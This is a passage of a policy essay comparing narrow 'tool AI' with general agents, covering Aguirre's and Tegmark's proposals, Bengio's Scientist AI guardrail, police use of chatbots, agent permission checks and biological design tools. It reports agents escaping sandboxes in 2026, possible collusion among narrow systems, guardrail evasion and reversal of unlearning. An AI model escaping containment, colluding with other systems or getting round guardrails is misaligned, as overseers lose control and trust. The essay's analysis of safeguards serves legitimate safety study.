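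For full AGI, as opposed to superintelligence, Aguirre relies much more on liability. He considers a limit on computing too blunt, because computing is only a rough guide to capability, which is itself only a rough guide to risk. Unless the limit was very low, it probably would not prevent the development of an AGI powerful enough to cause great harm. He therefore proposes strict liability for any system with all three properties, so developers would pay for the harm it caused even if nobody could prove they had been careless. Everyone involved in making the system would share responsibility, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A developer could return to the ordinary liability rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or by giving strong enough guarantees of safety.

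Legislators could introduce liability quickly, without first agreeing on detailed technical standards. But courts award damages after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks in the long run. He would let judges halt dangerous projects and would add a licensing system. The developer of a modest AI would only have to notify the regulator, while the developer of a very capable one would have to prove it safe before building it.

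### What companies could still build

These rules would leave a lot of powerful AI legal. Companies could sell narrow systems that far outperform people, general systems at about human level, and highly capable systems that only answer questions. Aguirre also suggests spending half a computing budget on general training and half on one specialty, which would produce a superhuman specialist with near-human general knowledge. He notes that DeepMind trained AlphaFold with about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4, so a system can be superhuman at one task and stay far below the limits.

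Companies could also combine limited parts into a larger system, as in Drexler's services model, as long as people could monitor how the parts worked together. If a company linked the parts to carry out long projects with nobody checking, the combined system would have all three properties, however limited each part was. A regulator would therefore have to apply the test to the whole system and repeat it whenever the company removed an approval step.

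For Aguirre, control means that people make the important decisions and that any autonomous part of a system comes with a guarantee. The guarantee is a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. Engineers already publish such figures for other safety-critical machines. For AI, he hopes to get them from mathematical proof, for example by proving that a person can always shut a program down. In 2025, such proofs were possible for short programs and simple properties. The July 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus still found that these methods could not give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

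In *Engineering the future*, the essay's chapter on tools, Aguirre asks whether society can manage powerful tools and answers "a clear...maybe". A tool could give a criminal the equivalent of a loyal team of chemists, or help companies manipulate their users. He thinks these dangers are probably manageable as long as tools stay about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. Developers have since built much more powerful systems, so his judgment does not apply to the tools companies could build now.

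He also concedes that the three properties are hard to keep apart. Developers who push one very far tend to increase the others, and an extremely general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. He suggests training systems to plan badly or to avoid questions about what to do. Either approach would make the product less useful, and customers who want plans will look for another supplier.

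Aguirre promises much less on jobs than on catastrophe. Without AGI, he expects AI agents to take over far fewer whole jobs, but he still thinks "huge labor displacement" is probable over a period of years, and that governments will probably have to give people a basic income or a share of assets. He cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and colleagues in which wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then collapse once machines have taken too many. Aguirre concludes that stopping short of AGI would keep the gains in productivity without the collapse in wages. But wages in the modelling depend on how much work machines do, so a large number of narrow products could together cause the collapse without any of them being AGI.

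### Tools that come with a guarantee

Max Tegmark, another co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, defines tool AI as AI that people can control. In his view, if a company can't give a quantitative guarantee of control, its product is not a tool and regulators should not allow its release. Tegmark compares this to aviation and medicines, where companies have to show their products are safe. He would restrict who can use tools that remain dangerous in the wrong hands, as governments do with plastic explosives.

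One critic objected that most people take "tool" to mean something that does nothing until a person uses it. Tegmark's definition would include an agent that works alone for weeks, provided someone had shown it to be controllable, so "build tool AI" comes close to meaning "build AI safely". The objection is fair. The definition excludes any system that could escape control, so the difficulty becomes proving that a system is controllable. Another critic argued that a perfectly obedient assistant could still write the code for something uncontrollable if a user asked. Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would ban unrestricted assistants of that power and allow more limited ones. His reply reintroduces limits on capability, which the definition does not mention.

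In August 2025, Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technology, published its Tool AI scenario, which describes a world that has chosen tools and where systems with limited agency deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote the scenario and interviewed specialists including Aguirre and Korinek. The institute presents it as one plausible future for 2035, to invite criticism, and not as a prediction or endorsement.

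Nearly all the experts preferred a future of this kind, at least for the near term. This surprised a reader who had run a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum in which only one of 39 people voted to ban AI agents. A member of the project team explained that the experts mostly saw tools as an interim solution that would leave the option of AGI open while society prepared for it. The scenario also includes public funds that own shares in AI infrastructure and robots and pay dividends to citizens, so tools alone were evidently not expected to protect people's incomes.

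The Singapore Consensus uses the same three properties as Aguirre and reproduces his diagram. It grades a robotic lawn mower as high in autonomy only and AlphaFold as high in intelligence only. A future car that outperforms every human driver would be high in both, but would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because it would be so narrow. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document, but Tegmark and Bengio both sat on its steering committee, so it isn't independent support for either proposal.

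It is more useful on how developers might limit each property. They can limit autonomy by confining an agent to a sandbox, a closed environment with few ways to affect anything outside. They can try to limit generality through "unlearning", which means training a model to lose a particular ability. They can limit intelligence by choosing a model no cleverer than the task requires. Unlearning is fragile, because attackers who can modify a model have restored the lost ability with several hundred steps of further training. In one study of biological hazards, leaving dangerous text out of the original training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning as methods applied after the initial training did.

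The document also reports that agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same language models do as chatbots. This supports Aguirre's view that autonomy adds risk even if intelligence stays the same. But the finding is about misuse and doesn't show how often an agent would escape control without anyone asking it to.

### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a general and intelligent system without goals. It would explain the world and predict events but not try to bring anything about. They split agency into intelligence, goals and "affordances", the ways a system can act on the world. In their view, a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. They would both remove the system's goals and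 restrict its actions to giving probabilities, in case one of these safeguards fails.

The design has two parts. The first is a world model, which produces many possible theories to explain the data. It gives each theory a weight that depends on how well it fits and how simple it is:

weight of a theory ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

The other part is an inference machine, a neural network that answers questions. It estimates the probability of an answer by averaging over all the theories according to their weights:

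P(answer | question) = sum over theories of P(answer | question, theory) × weight of the theory

The weights in this formula add up to 1. Suppose two equally simple theories explain a chemical plant's data equally well. Under one, closing a certain valve is harmless, and under the other, it has a 20% chance of causing an explosion. Scientist AI would give each theory a weight of one half and report a 10% risk. With ordinary training, a network might settle on the harmless theory and report no risk, because nothing in the training penalises it for ignoring the other theory.

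Today's language models learn to imitate what people write, including lies and mistakes. Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its data only as evidence that someone wrote it. The sentence being true would be one possible explanation for why they wrote it, among others such as the writer's motives. Bengio and colleagues hope this would produce an honest system.

The proposal gives several reasons to expect the system to stay free of goals. Every question has one correct probability, so the system can't choose among answers to influence people. It keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-term plan hard to sustain. A theory with a hidden agenda would need extra instructions, and only ten more bits would divide its weight by 1,024. Developers would also train the system on fixed data, without rewarding it for anything that happens in the world.

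Even accurate predictions can influence events, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. If any of several forecasts would come true once published, even an honest predictor would in effect choose the outcome by choosing which forecast to give. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The system could not then choose a prediction for its effects, although the prediction might be wrong once people read it.

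All these arguments describe the ideal version, whereas a real neural network would only approximate the correct probabilities. The training methods had so far worked only on short theories in particular fields, and according to the paper, nobody had yet shown how to scale them up. The paper's more modest near-term plan is therefore to adapt an existing language model to estimate risks. In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI. A year later, the Singapore Consensus still described it as a possible check on agents' actions.

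### Checking what agents do

As a guardrail, Scientist AI would review each action an agent proposed. It would consider every plausible reading of the safety rules, estimate the probability that the action would break at least one of them, and block the action if that probability was too high. Bengio and colleagues would also use it on narrow agents, such as a self-driving car or a robot that runs drug experiments. They think people might operate these agents safely because the agents have little knowledge or ability outside their own field. But a guardrail could catch harm that a narrow agent could not foresee.

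The paper warns that narrow systems might collude. This is a problem for any rule that judges systems one at a time, because several limited agents could together do what none could do alone. A guardrail that checked single actions could also miss collusion, because each step might be harmless on its own. The guardrail would need to track what all the agents were doing.

Someone also has to choose how likely harm must be before the guardrail blocks an action. If the threshold is one in a million and an agent takes ten million actions a day, even a perfectly accurate guardrail could let through up to ten harmful actions a day on average. A much lower threshold would block a lot of useful work and require accurate estimates of tiny probabilities. Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Companies would therefore have to improve their guardrails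 as fast as their agents, even though they would mainly be selling the agents.

Scientist AI would also help people do research, which partly answers Gwern's argument that agents learn better because they can act. It could work out which experiment would most reduce the uncertainty between competing theories, and people would then run it and add the result to the data. This recovers much of the advantage of choosing what to observe, but it is slower than letting an agent run the laboratory.

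### Turning the predictor into an agent

Someone could easily build an agent out of a good predictor, and a more accurate predictor would make a better agent. Bengio and colleagues describe a program that repeatedly queries Scientist AI about what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answer, and adds the resulting observations to the next query. This loop is the thin layer that Barak described, and it supplies everything the designers had left out.

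The design still has some value, because the agent's goal would come from a person and the predictor inside would still have no reason to hide anything. An agent that picked up its goals by accident in training might be much harder to trust. The paper suggests that a Scientist AI with such a loop and suitable guardrails would be a good starting point for building safer agents. But asking a predictor for plans can bring back the danger that Bostrom saw in planning software.

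The main proposed defence is to have a second copy of Scientist AI check the questions and answers and withhold anything too dangerous. This works if the company runs the system on its own computers, but anyone who stole the model could leave out the second copy and add the loop. Scientist AI therefore offers more protection against an accidental loss of control than against people who want an agent. Bengio and colleagues say that technical solutions will not be enough without laws and treaties.

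Aguirre's plan depends even more on agreement between governments. He thinks the United States and China must each decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence, and can then verify each other's compliance through the supply of chips. If only one country banned it, developers could move elsewhere. The competitive pressure that favours agents makes this decision the hard part. Hardware controls take effect only after a government has decided, although the assurance that a rival couldn't cheat unnoticed might make the decision easier. A country that expected to win the race would have little use for that assurance.

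Bengio and colleagues are less confident that agreements would hold. They think rules could reduce but not eliminate the danger of a hostile group building a rogue superintelligence, and that people might need a safe superintelligent agent to defend themselves. They intend Scientist AI partly to help find out whether such an agent is possible. Their proposal therefore does not rule out building very powerful agents later. Neither does Aguirre's, which would allow AGI if developers learned to control it and humanity as a whole chose to have it.

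Aguirre argues for waiting because people can build AGI later but can't undo a disaster. He acknowledges that slower cures for diseases would be a real drawback. But he thinks tools could provide almost everything people want, and quotes the economist Michael Webb's estimate that GPT-4-level models could power 20 or 30 years of strong growth. He also says that almost everyone would still enjoy the rewards of AGI after a delay. This is too optimistic if the delay is long, because people who die of a disease that AGI would have cured get nothing from a later cure. How much these deaths should count against waiting depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much faster AGI would find cures than scientists with good tools, and nobody has reliable figures for either.

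### Keeping control without a ban

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can keep control of AI without drastic restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They reject treating AI as a separate, highly autonomous species. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly in areas where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time to find problems and write rules.

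Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without approving every action or building a new kind of AI. Engineers already supervise complicated machines by monitoring them, restricting their permissions and installing automatic cut-offs, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI in the same way. They also think that restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile, since everyone would depend on those developers getting it right. This is a serious objection to Aguirre's licences and limits, which would give governments and a few chip companies a lot of power.

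The events of 2026 are mixed evidence for this position. Secure environments are one of the ordinary safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, and agents escaped from some that their developers had believed secure. But the Singapore Consensus judged that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. If so, the immediate problem is that companies don't use the safeguards they have, and better enforcement might achieve a lot without a ban. Even then, the same safeguards might not contain much more capable agents.

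The expectation of slow adoption also doesn't cover AI companies' own use of their models. A hospital may take years to approve an AI system, but an AI company can give its newest model wide permissions on its own computers as soon as training ends. The agents that escaped in 2026 did so from inside AI companies, before any customer could decide whether to adopt them.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that November, when they launched the research organisation STABL. They describe advanced AI as transformative, but still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than progress in capabilities does. They want institutional reform and a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected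 defence. They treat whether AI could improve itself as an open question that needs evidence.

Resilience helps against deliberate misuse, which the two proposals handle poorly. Faster repair of software flaws, for example, protects people whether the attacker is a runaway agent, a criminal with a narrow tool or someone who has turned a predictor into an agent by running it in a loop. But resilience helps only if society survives the initial harm, and Aguirre and Bengio worry most about harms from which nobody could recover.

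The two camps differ less on what AI should be allowed to run than their policies suggest. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and his co-authors, including forecasters who expected much faster progress, agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems autonomously. Aguirre would want the same restriction, but he would also stop companies from building the most dangerous systems because he doubts that anyone could keep them from controlling critical systems once they existed.

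## Policing: the case for preferring tools that can be tested

Many organisations have to choose between a narrow AI tool and a general one, though few will ever have to decide whether to build a superintelligence. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) recommend that police forces choose the narrow tool wherever one would do the job and the data and expertise to build it are available. They would require a force that picks a general model to record why no narrow tool would work. They are concerned about ordinary errors, such as a case summary that leaves out the sign that a child is at risk.

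### How a bounded task makes testing possible

A developer building a narrow tool has to decide what counts as a correct answer. For a program that matches faces, the developer collects pairs of photographs, labels each pair as the same person or different people, and trains the program to make fewer mistakes. The developer then measures the error rate on pairs held back from training. A police force can repeat the test on its own photographs and compare the errors by ethnicity, sex or age. It can also change one input at a time to see what affects the result. Because the program produces only a score, it is fairly clear which part of a decision comes from the program and which from the officer's judgement.

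A force can also use the same figures to notice later failures. If a program got 2% of cases wrong in testing and now gets 6% of a monthly sample wrong, something has changed. Relins and Birks add that narrow tools are slow and expensive to build, so there are few enough for auditors to keep up with.

An officer can put a general model to a new use just by writing a prompt. The output is usually prose, and there is no agreed standard for a correct summary of a witness interview. A summary can omit an important detail even if every sentence in it is true. Bias may appear only in the wording, for example if the model calls one group's behaviour "aggressive" and another's "distressed". The model can generate an explanation of its answer, but Relins and Birks cite experiments in which such explanations did not reflect what had determined the output. Any test result also applies only to the version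 tested, which the supplier may soon replace.

Many police guidelines rely on a person to check the output. Relins and Birks call this incoherent for analytical work, because an officer has to go through the whole interview to check a summary properly, which uses up the time the summary was meant to save. This objection is strong where the likely error is an omission, but much weaker where the output contains claims an officer can look up, such as a quotation that takes seconds to compare with the transcript.

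They also go too far in treating every use of a general model as untestable, because how well a use can be tested depends at least as much on the task as on the model. If a force uses a fixed version of such a model to copy dates of birth from forms, each answer is right or wrong, and the force can measure the error rate much as it would for a narrow tool.

### General chatbots in police work

Relins and Birks base their argument on published AI research and do not study particular deployments. Their examples of policing failures are hypothetical, but police in England and Wales have had real failures.

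West Midlands Police used Copilot, Microsoft's general assistant, while preparing the case for banning supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. The force's report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham. According to Gizmodo, the two clubs had never played each other, and Microsoft could not reproduce the error. Engineers can't easily confirm that they have fixed a fault they can't reproduce. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the chief constable had repeatedly told Parliament that no AI was involved. He corrected this in January 2026, after an inquiry by the chief inspector of constabulary, whose interim report Commsrisk quotes. Human reviewers missed the mistake, though they could have caught it by checking a list of fixtures.

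In another case, an officer gave Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for a statement that would achieve the highest sentence and make a judge weep. Dolan and Hill (2026) describe the court's ruling that September in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*. The judges called the officer's conduct "deplorable" but found that the statement had not lengthened the 44-month sentence, because the sentencing judge had relied only on facts the victim had actually given. Dolan and Hill blame the officer's corruption of the evidence more than the technology, and Copilot did produce what the officer requested. Still, a program that only transcribed interviews could not have written the statement.

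A Derbyshire detective is under criminal investigation for allegedly using a chatbot to produce paperwork meant to influence charging decisions. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) reports that several rape convictions are under review as a result. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot* adds that the police watchdog is looking into alleged gross misconduct.

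In February, Katz (2026), writing for the UK government, promised that police AI tools would be rigorously tested before operational use. By June, police leaders had told forces to pause some uses of generative AI, including the preparation of court statements. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, says several forces had begun using commercial tools before anyone had fully assessed them.

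Rules on what a force may buy also don't stop officers from using free chatbots on their own phones. Handlogten (2026), in *Are your employees using AI tools you haven’t approved?*, searched for American guidance on this and found none from state attorneys general or the state offices that oversee criminal justice data. The FBI's security policy for such data, updated in June 2026, has no rule on generative AI.

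### When no narrow tool exists

Relins and Birks concede that agencies will often find no viable narrow tool, because the training data don't exist, the task is too new or development would cost too much. This is probably true of report writing, which police particularly want help with. ABC 10 News' *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of Michigan departments that use AI for it.

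*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes a truly narrow language model, built to analyse the loads on rotating shafts. The model has 37.5 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and training it took 60,000 problems that conventional software had solved and checked. On 6,000 new problems, every answer had a valid structure and passed the automatic numerical checks, although 15% of the answers at the hardest level did not end properly. When asked about history or literature, the model produced repetitive nonsense that no user would mistake for an answer.

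That kind of visible failure is very useful, but police can't easily copy the method, because no software can generate 60,000 witness interviews with provably correct summaries. Leitão Filho and colleagues also did not compare their model with a general one given the same extra training, so its accuracy may come from good data rather than from a lack of other knowledge. The model's obvious failure outside its field is better evidence for narrow training than its accuracy is.

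Where no narrow tool is available, Relins and Birks want police to pause operational use of general models until researchers have developed tests for particular police tasks. An independent regulator would then decide which uses to allow, and could suspend them if a model changed. Relins and Birks acknowledge that no country has such a regulator. Their preference for narrow tools therefore applies only where a force has a real choice, and in many other cases they advise waiting.

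Waiting has drawbacks too, which the paper mentions but doesn't measure. Officers spend a lot of time on paperwork that a general model might shorten, and a delayed investigation can leave someone in danger. The British government has chosen to test and deploy at the same time. Science and Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026) describes a national centre with £75 million over three years to develop, test and roll out AI tools. Relins and Birks would give testing to a body independent of the police and of the government's productivity targets, since a centre whose purpose is to spread AI may find it awkward to reject a product.

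### Generality as a source of hazard

A tool can pass every test and still contribute to an accident. System safety, a branch of engineering, therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system of machines, people and procedures. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies this idea to general-purpose AI. Planes can fly safely even though weather forecasts are often wrong, because crews receive live measurements and train for sudden changes. A perfectly reliable facial recognition system can still cause grave harm if its owner uses it to persecute a minority.

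Dobbe objects to generality because of what the engineer Nancy Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what a bridge designer can attempt, but software has no such physical limit. Developers keep adding functions and patching each problem with more code, until nobody understands what the program should do or must never do. General models are an extreme case, because they have no fixed task and even their makers can't fully explain how they work. When other companies build products on such a model, its developers are also far removed from the people who know how a custody desk or an emergency call centre operates. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that many safety-critical jobs call for simpler models.

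This conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. If safety is a property of the whole system, engineers may be able to compensate for a general model's errors, as airlines do for bad forecasts. Many narrow tools together can also form a complicated system. In *Police use of AI*, a post for the campaign group Liberty, Cardoso (2026) cites a map of more than 70 AI tools in use by police in England and Wales. But a general model can fail in many more ways, and designers can't guard against failures they haven't thought of. One way to reduce the number of possible failures is to keep the model but restrict what it can do.

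### A general model with narrow permissions

Hong and colleagues, whose airline agent could cancel flights that had already departed, began their detailed study of this approach by reviewing 80 sets of tests for the safety and security of AI agents. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety rules, and another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only five contained general rules precise enough to check, and all five were for agents with a fixed job. This supports the view that a bounded task makes a system easier to assure, although these agents ran on general models.

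They then checked whether ordinary software could enforce each of the rules for an airline agent, an in-car voice assistant and a medical records assistant. It could enforce 42 of 51 airline rules, 17 of 18 car rules and 34 of 57 medical rules. All but five of the 93 enforceable rules needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the person who wants to cancel it. A language model had written the medical rules, so that result is weaker evidence about what a real hospital would require.

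To find out whether the checks made agents less useful, Hong and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without them.

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

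The checks reduced violations to zero by design, because the study counted only the rules that software could enforce. The airline agent's gains in completed tasks could be due to chance, since there were only 50 tasks, but the gains for the car and medical assistants in the table were statistically significant. Agents probably completed more tasks because a blocked agent received a message explaining the problem and could try something else.

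Narrower permissions reduced rule-breaking even without checks. A medical agent that could send any kind of request to the database broke a rule in 39% of tasks, compared with 23% for an agent limited to eight functions. The limited agent completed slightly fewer tasks, 59% against 64%, but it completed 67% with the checks. The main drawback is that writing the rules takes expert work. Hong and colleagues left out ten enforceable medical rules because they would have needed a specialist to list details such as the right dosage units for each drug.

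A police force could use the same method to stop an assistant from opening a file unless the officer is assigned to the case. But a lot of what police want from general models is text, and permission checks can't stop a model from making things up. The football match that Copilot invented would have passed any such check. Relins and Birks argue that the distinction between narrow and general "must follow the model, not the wrapper". They are right when the concern is whether a model's text is true, but Hong and colleagues show that the wrapper makes a large difference to what an agent can do.

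### The record of narrow police tools

Relins and Birks accept that narrow AI has a poor record in criminal justice. When South Wales Police scanned crowds around the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, its facial recognition system produced 2,470 alerts, 2,297 of them wrong. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had used the technology unlawfully, partly because it had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, although it could have done so.

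Human review of a narrow tool's output can fail as well. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after software matched his old driving licence photograph to a blurry image from a shop camera. They held him for about 30 hours.

Outsiders can at least discover such failures when the output is easy to score. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup compared 23,631 predictions made by a crime-forecasting program for Plainfield, New Jersey, with later crime reports, and fewer than 100 matched. The journalists could check the predictions because each one named a type of crime, a place and a time. Thousands of chatbot summaries would be much harder to score.

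A crime-forecasting program can score well on a test against police records and still repeat their bias, because the records show where officers found crime, which depends on where they looked. The statisticians Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published forecasting algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. It would have sent officers to target Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

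Testing also can't show which errors are fair. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. Among people in one Florida county who did not reoffend, the program had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The program's maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

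Both statements can be true. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 300 of 1,000 in another. A program flags 65% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

| | Reoffenders flagged | Others flagged | Share of non-reoffenders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 325 | 217 | 217 of 500, or 43% |
| Second group | 195 | 130 | 130 of 700, or 19% |

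Flagged people in both groups are equally likely to reoffend, yet an innocent person in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged. When the groups reoffend at different rates, only a program that predicts perfectly can equalise all three measures. A test can reveal this conflict, but a court or legislature has to decide which measure matters most.

Testing also doesn't settle what a tool should be used for. The Home Office money that helps pay for PoliceAI also covers 40 more live facial recognition units, which will triple current capacity. A rule that favours narrow, measurable tools gives no reason to object to them, since facial recognition is one of the most measurable tools police have. Cardoso complains that forces introduced it without governance or oversight, and a lower error rate would not fix that. If a system correctly identified everyone at a peaceful protest,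 it would pass its accuracy test, but the protesters would still need legal protection from its use.

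## Biological design tools: narrow systems with catastrophic uses

Many people who favour narrow AI cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, folded into a shape that largely determines what it does and which drugs can bind to it. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which solved this problem in 2020, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids alone and is often about as accurate as an experiment.

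Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million predicted protein structures for free. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaFold* that over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries had used it by late 2025. Hassabis and Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for the work. The results the team credits to the program include the structure of the main protein in "bad" cholesterol, which had eluded biologists for decades. Other researchers have used it to study a protein that helps honeybees fight disease.

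Developers choose their best examples, but outside studies also find large effects. In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45% to 49% more experimental protein structures than a baseline of other structural biologists. Clinical articles were also twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold 2. Innovation Growth Lab (2025), which ran the study with support from Google DeepMind, says it kept full control of the methods. Some of the difference may come from which laboratories adopted the program, since productive ones tend to try new tools early.

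NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026) summarises a field-wide study by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein. Laboratories did not produce fewer experimental structures once free predictions were available, and they began using the predictions as starting points for interpreting their own data. Research on proteins with no previously solved structure grew by 16% to 25% relative to research on other proteins. Hill and Stein found no change yet in early-stage drug development. AlphaFold has therefore helped experimental biologists without replacing them, but most of the hoped-for medicines have not yet been developed.

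### From predicting proteins to designing viruses

AlphaFold 2 only makes predictions, but related systems design new molecules, which makes misuse a much more serious concern.

In 2022, researchers took a drug-discovery model that normally avoided toxic molecules and had it search for them instead. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidates, including known toxic agents and new ones, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). The researchers did not make any of the molecules, and turning one into a weapon would take much more work. But the model was still a narrow tool when it searched for poisons, since designing drugs and finding poisons both require a model that can recognise toxicity.

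In 2025, researchers used Evo and Evo 2, models trained on DNA, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. In laboratory tests, 16 of the genomes produced working viruses. Several were more infectious than the natural virus they were based on, according to BlueDot Impact (2025). Bacteriophages do not infect people, and some can be used to treat bacterial infections. The result matters for safety because a narrow model designed a whole working virus, while earlier models had designed only parts.

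Designing a human pathogen would still be a large step further. Chan and colleagues found no published case in which anyone had used AI to design a new human pathogen and then shown in the laboratory that it worked. A dangerous virus would have to reproduce in people, spread between them and evade their immune systems, and a new sequence won't necessarily produce a virus that can do any of these things. Later work also found that Evo 2 produced working bacteriophages only when their genomes were fairly close to known ones. A similar limit for human viruses would not rule out serious harm, because known viruses can already be dangerous.

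Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that debates about AGI distract from such risks. An expert who wanted to make a biological weapon would need a model that was good at biology, whether or not it could also write essays or book flights. This example supports the claim better than the article's others do, because the biology models themselves are narrow. The other harms it mentions, translators losing work to AI and a chatbot flattering vulnerable users, came largely from general-purpose models.

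### How many tools are open to misuse

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for these tools in September 2025. They found 1,131 tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of how pathogens behave (Zakaria 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They then assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail, considering what each could contribute to misuse and how mature and available it was.

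RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern. Another 15 are "Amber", which calls for a closer look, and the remaining 29 need no immediate action. Some of the red tools can help predict which mutations would let a virus escape immunity. Vaccine developers want the same predictions to prepare for new variants.

Bengio and colleagues add that 8 of the 13 red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, so anyone could download and modify them. That share is high partly because availability counts towards the rating. More tellingly, Chan and colleagues report that a tool's capacity for misuse did not correlate with how easy it was to obtain. Developers apparently guarded the dangerous tools no more closely than the harmless ones. In a separate survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% had any safeguards.

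The team picked the 57 tools because they were advanced, so the results don't imply that a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. RAND is now building an observatory to keep the ratings up to date, but *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* describes it as relying on literature reviews. A review can establish what developers say their tool does, but an attacker might be able to do more or less with it. The same post argues that researchers have done much more to measure biological risks from general-purpose AI than from specialised models.

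Many of these tools also need only modest computing power and public data, as Zakaria points out, so Aguirre's proposed limits on computing would miss them. One careful company can't keep control of the field either. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) reported in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that in May 2026 the makers of ESMFold2 released an open-source atlas of predicted proteins that goes well beyond AlphaFold's.

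### Experts, novices and agents

Most biological tools are hard to use. A user has to know which one suits the problem, prepare the data, often write code, and judge whether the result makes biological sense. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, therefore distinguishes two dangers. AI could raise the ceiling of harm by letting experts do things nobody could do before. It could also lower the barrier to entry by letting people with less training do what experts already can.

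Specialised tools mainly affect the ceiling and general assistants mainly affect the barrier, but both have exceptions. Hassabis and colleagues describe two Turkish undergraduates who taught themselves structural biology from online AlphaFold tutorials and then published 15 papers. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the best general model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialties averaged 22.1%. A general model might therefore help an expert too, although answering questions about experiments is easier than carrying them out.

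There is evidence that specialised tools have raised the ceiling on what people can design, but it covers only components and bacteriophages. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that neither chatbots nor biological tools posed an immediate risk. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a US National Academies report that predates the bacteriophage work, found that models had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. It has since become possible to design a working virus of at least one simple kind, but there is much less evidence that a model can design a virus to harm people.

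The best laboratory evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading chatbots with some of their safety filters switched off. Only 5.2% of the chatbot group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

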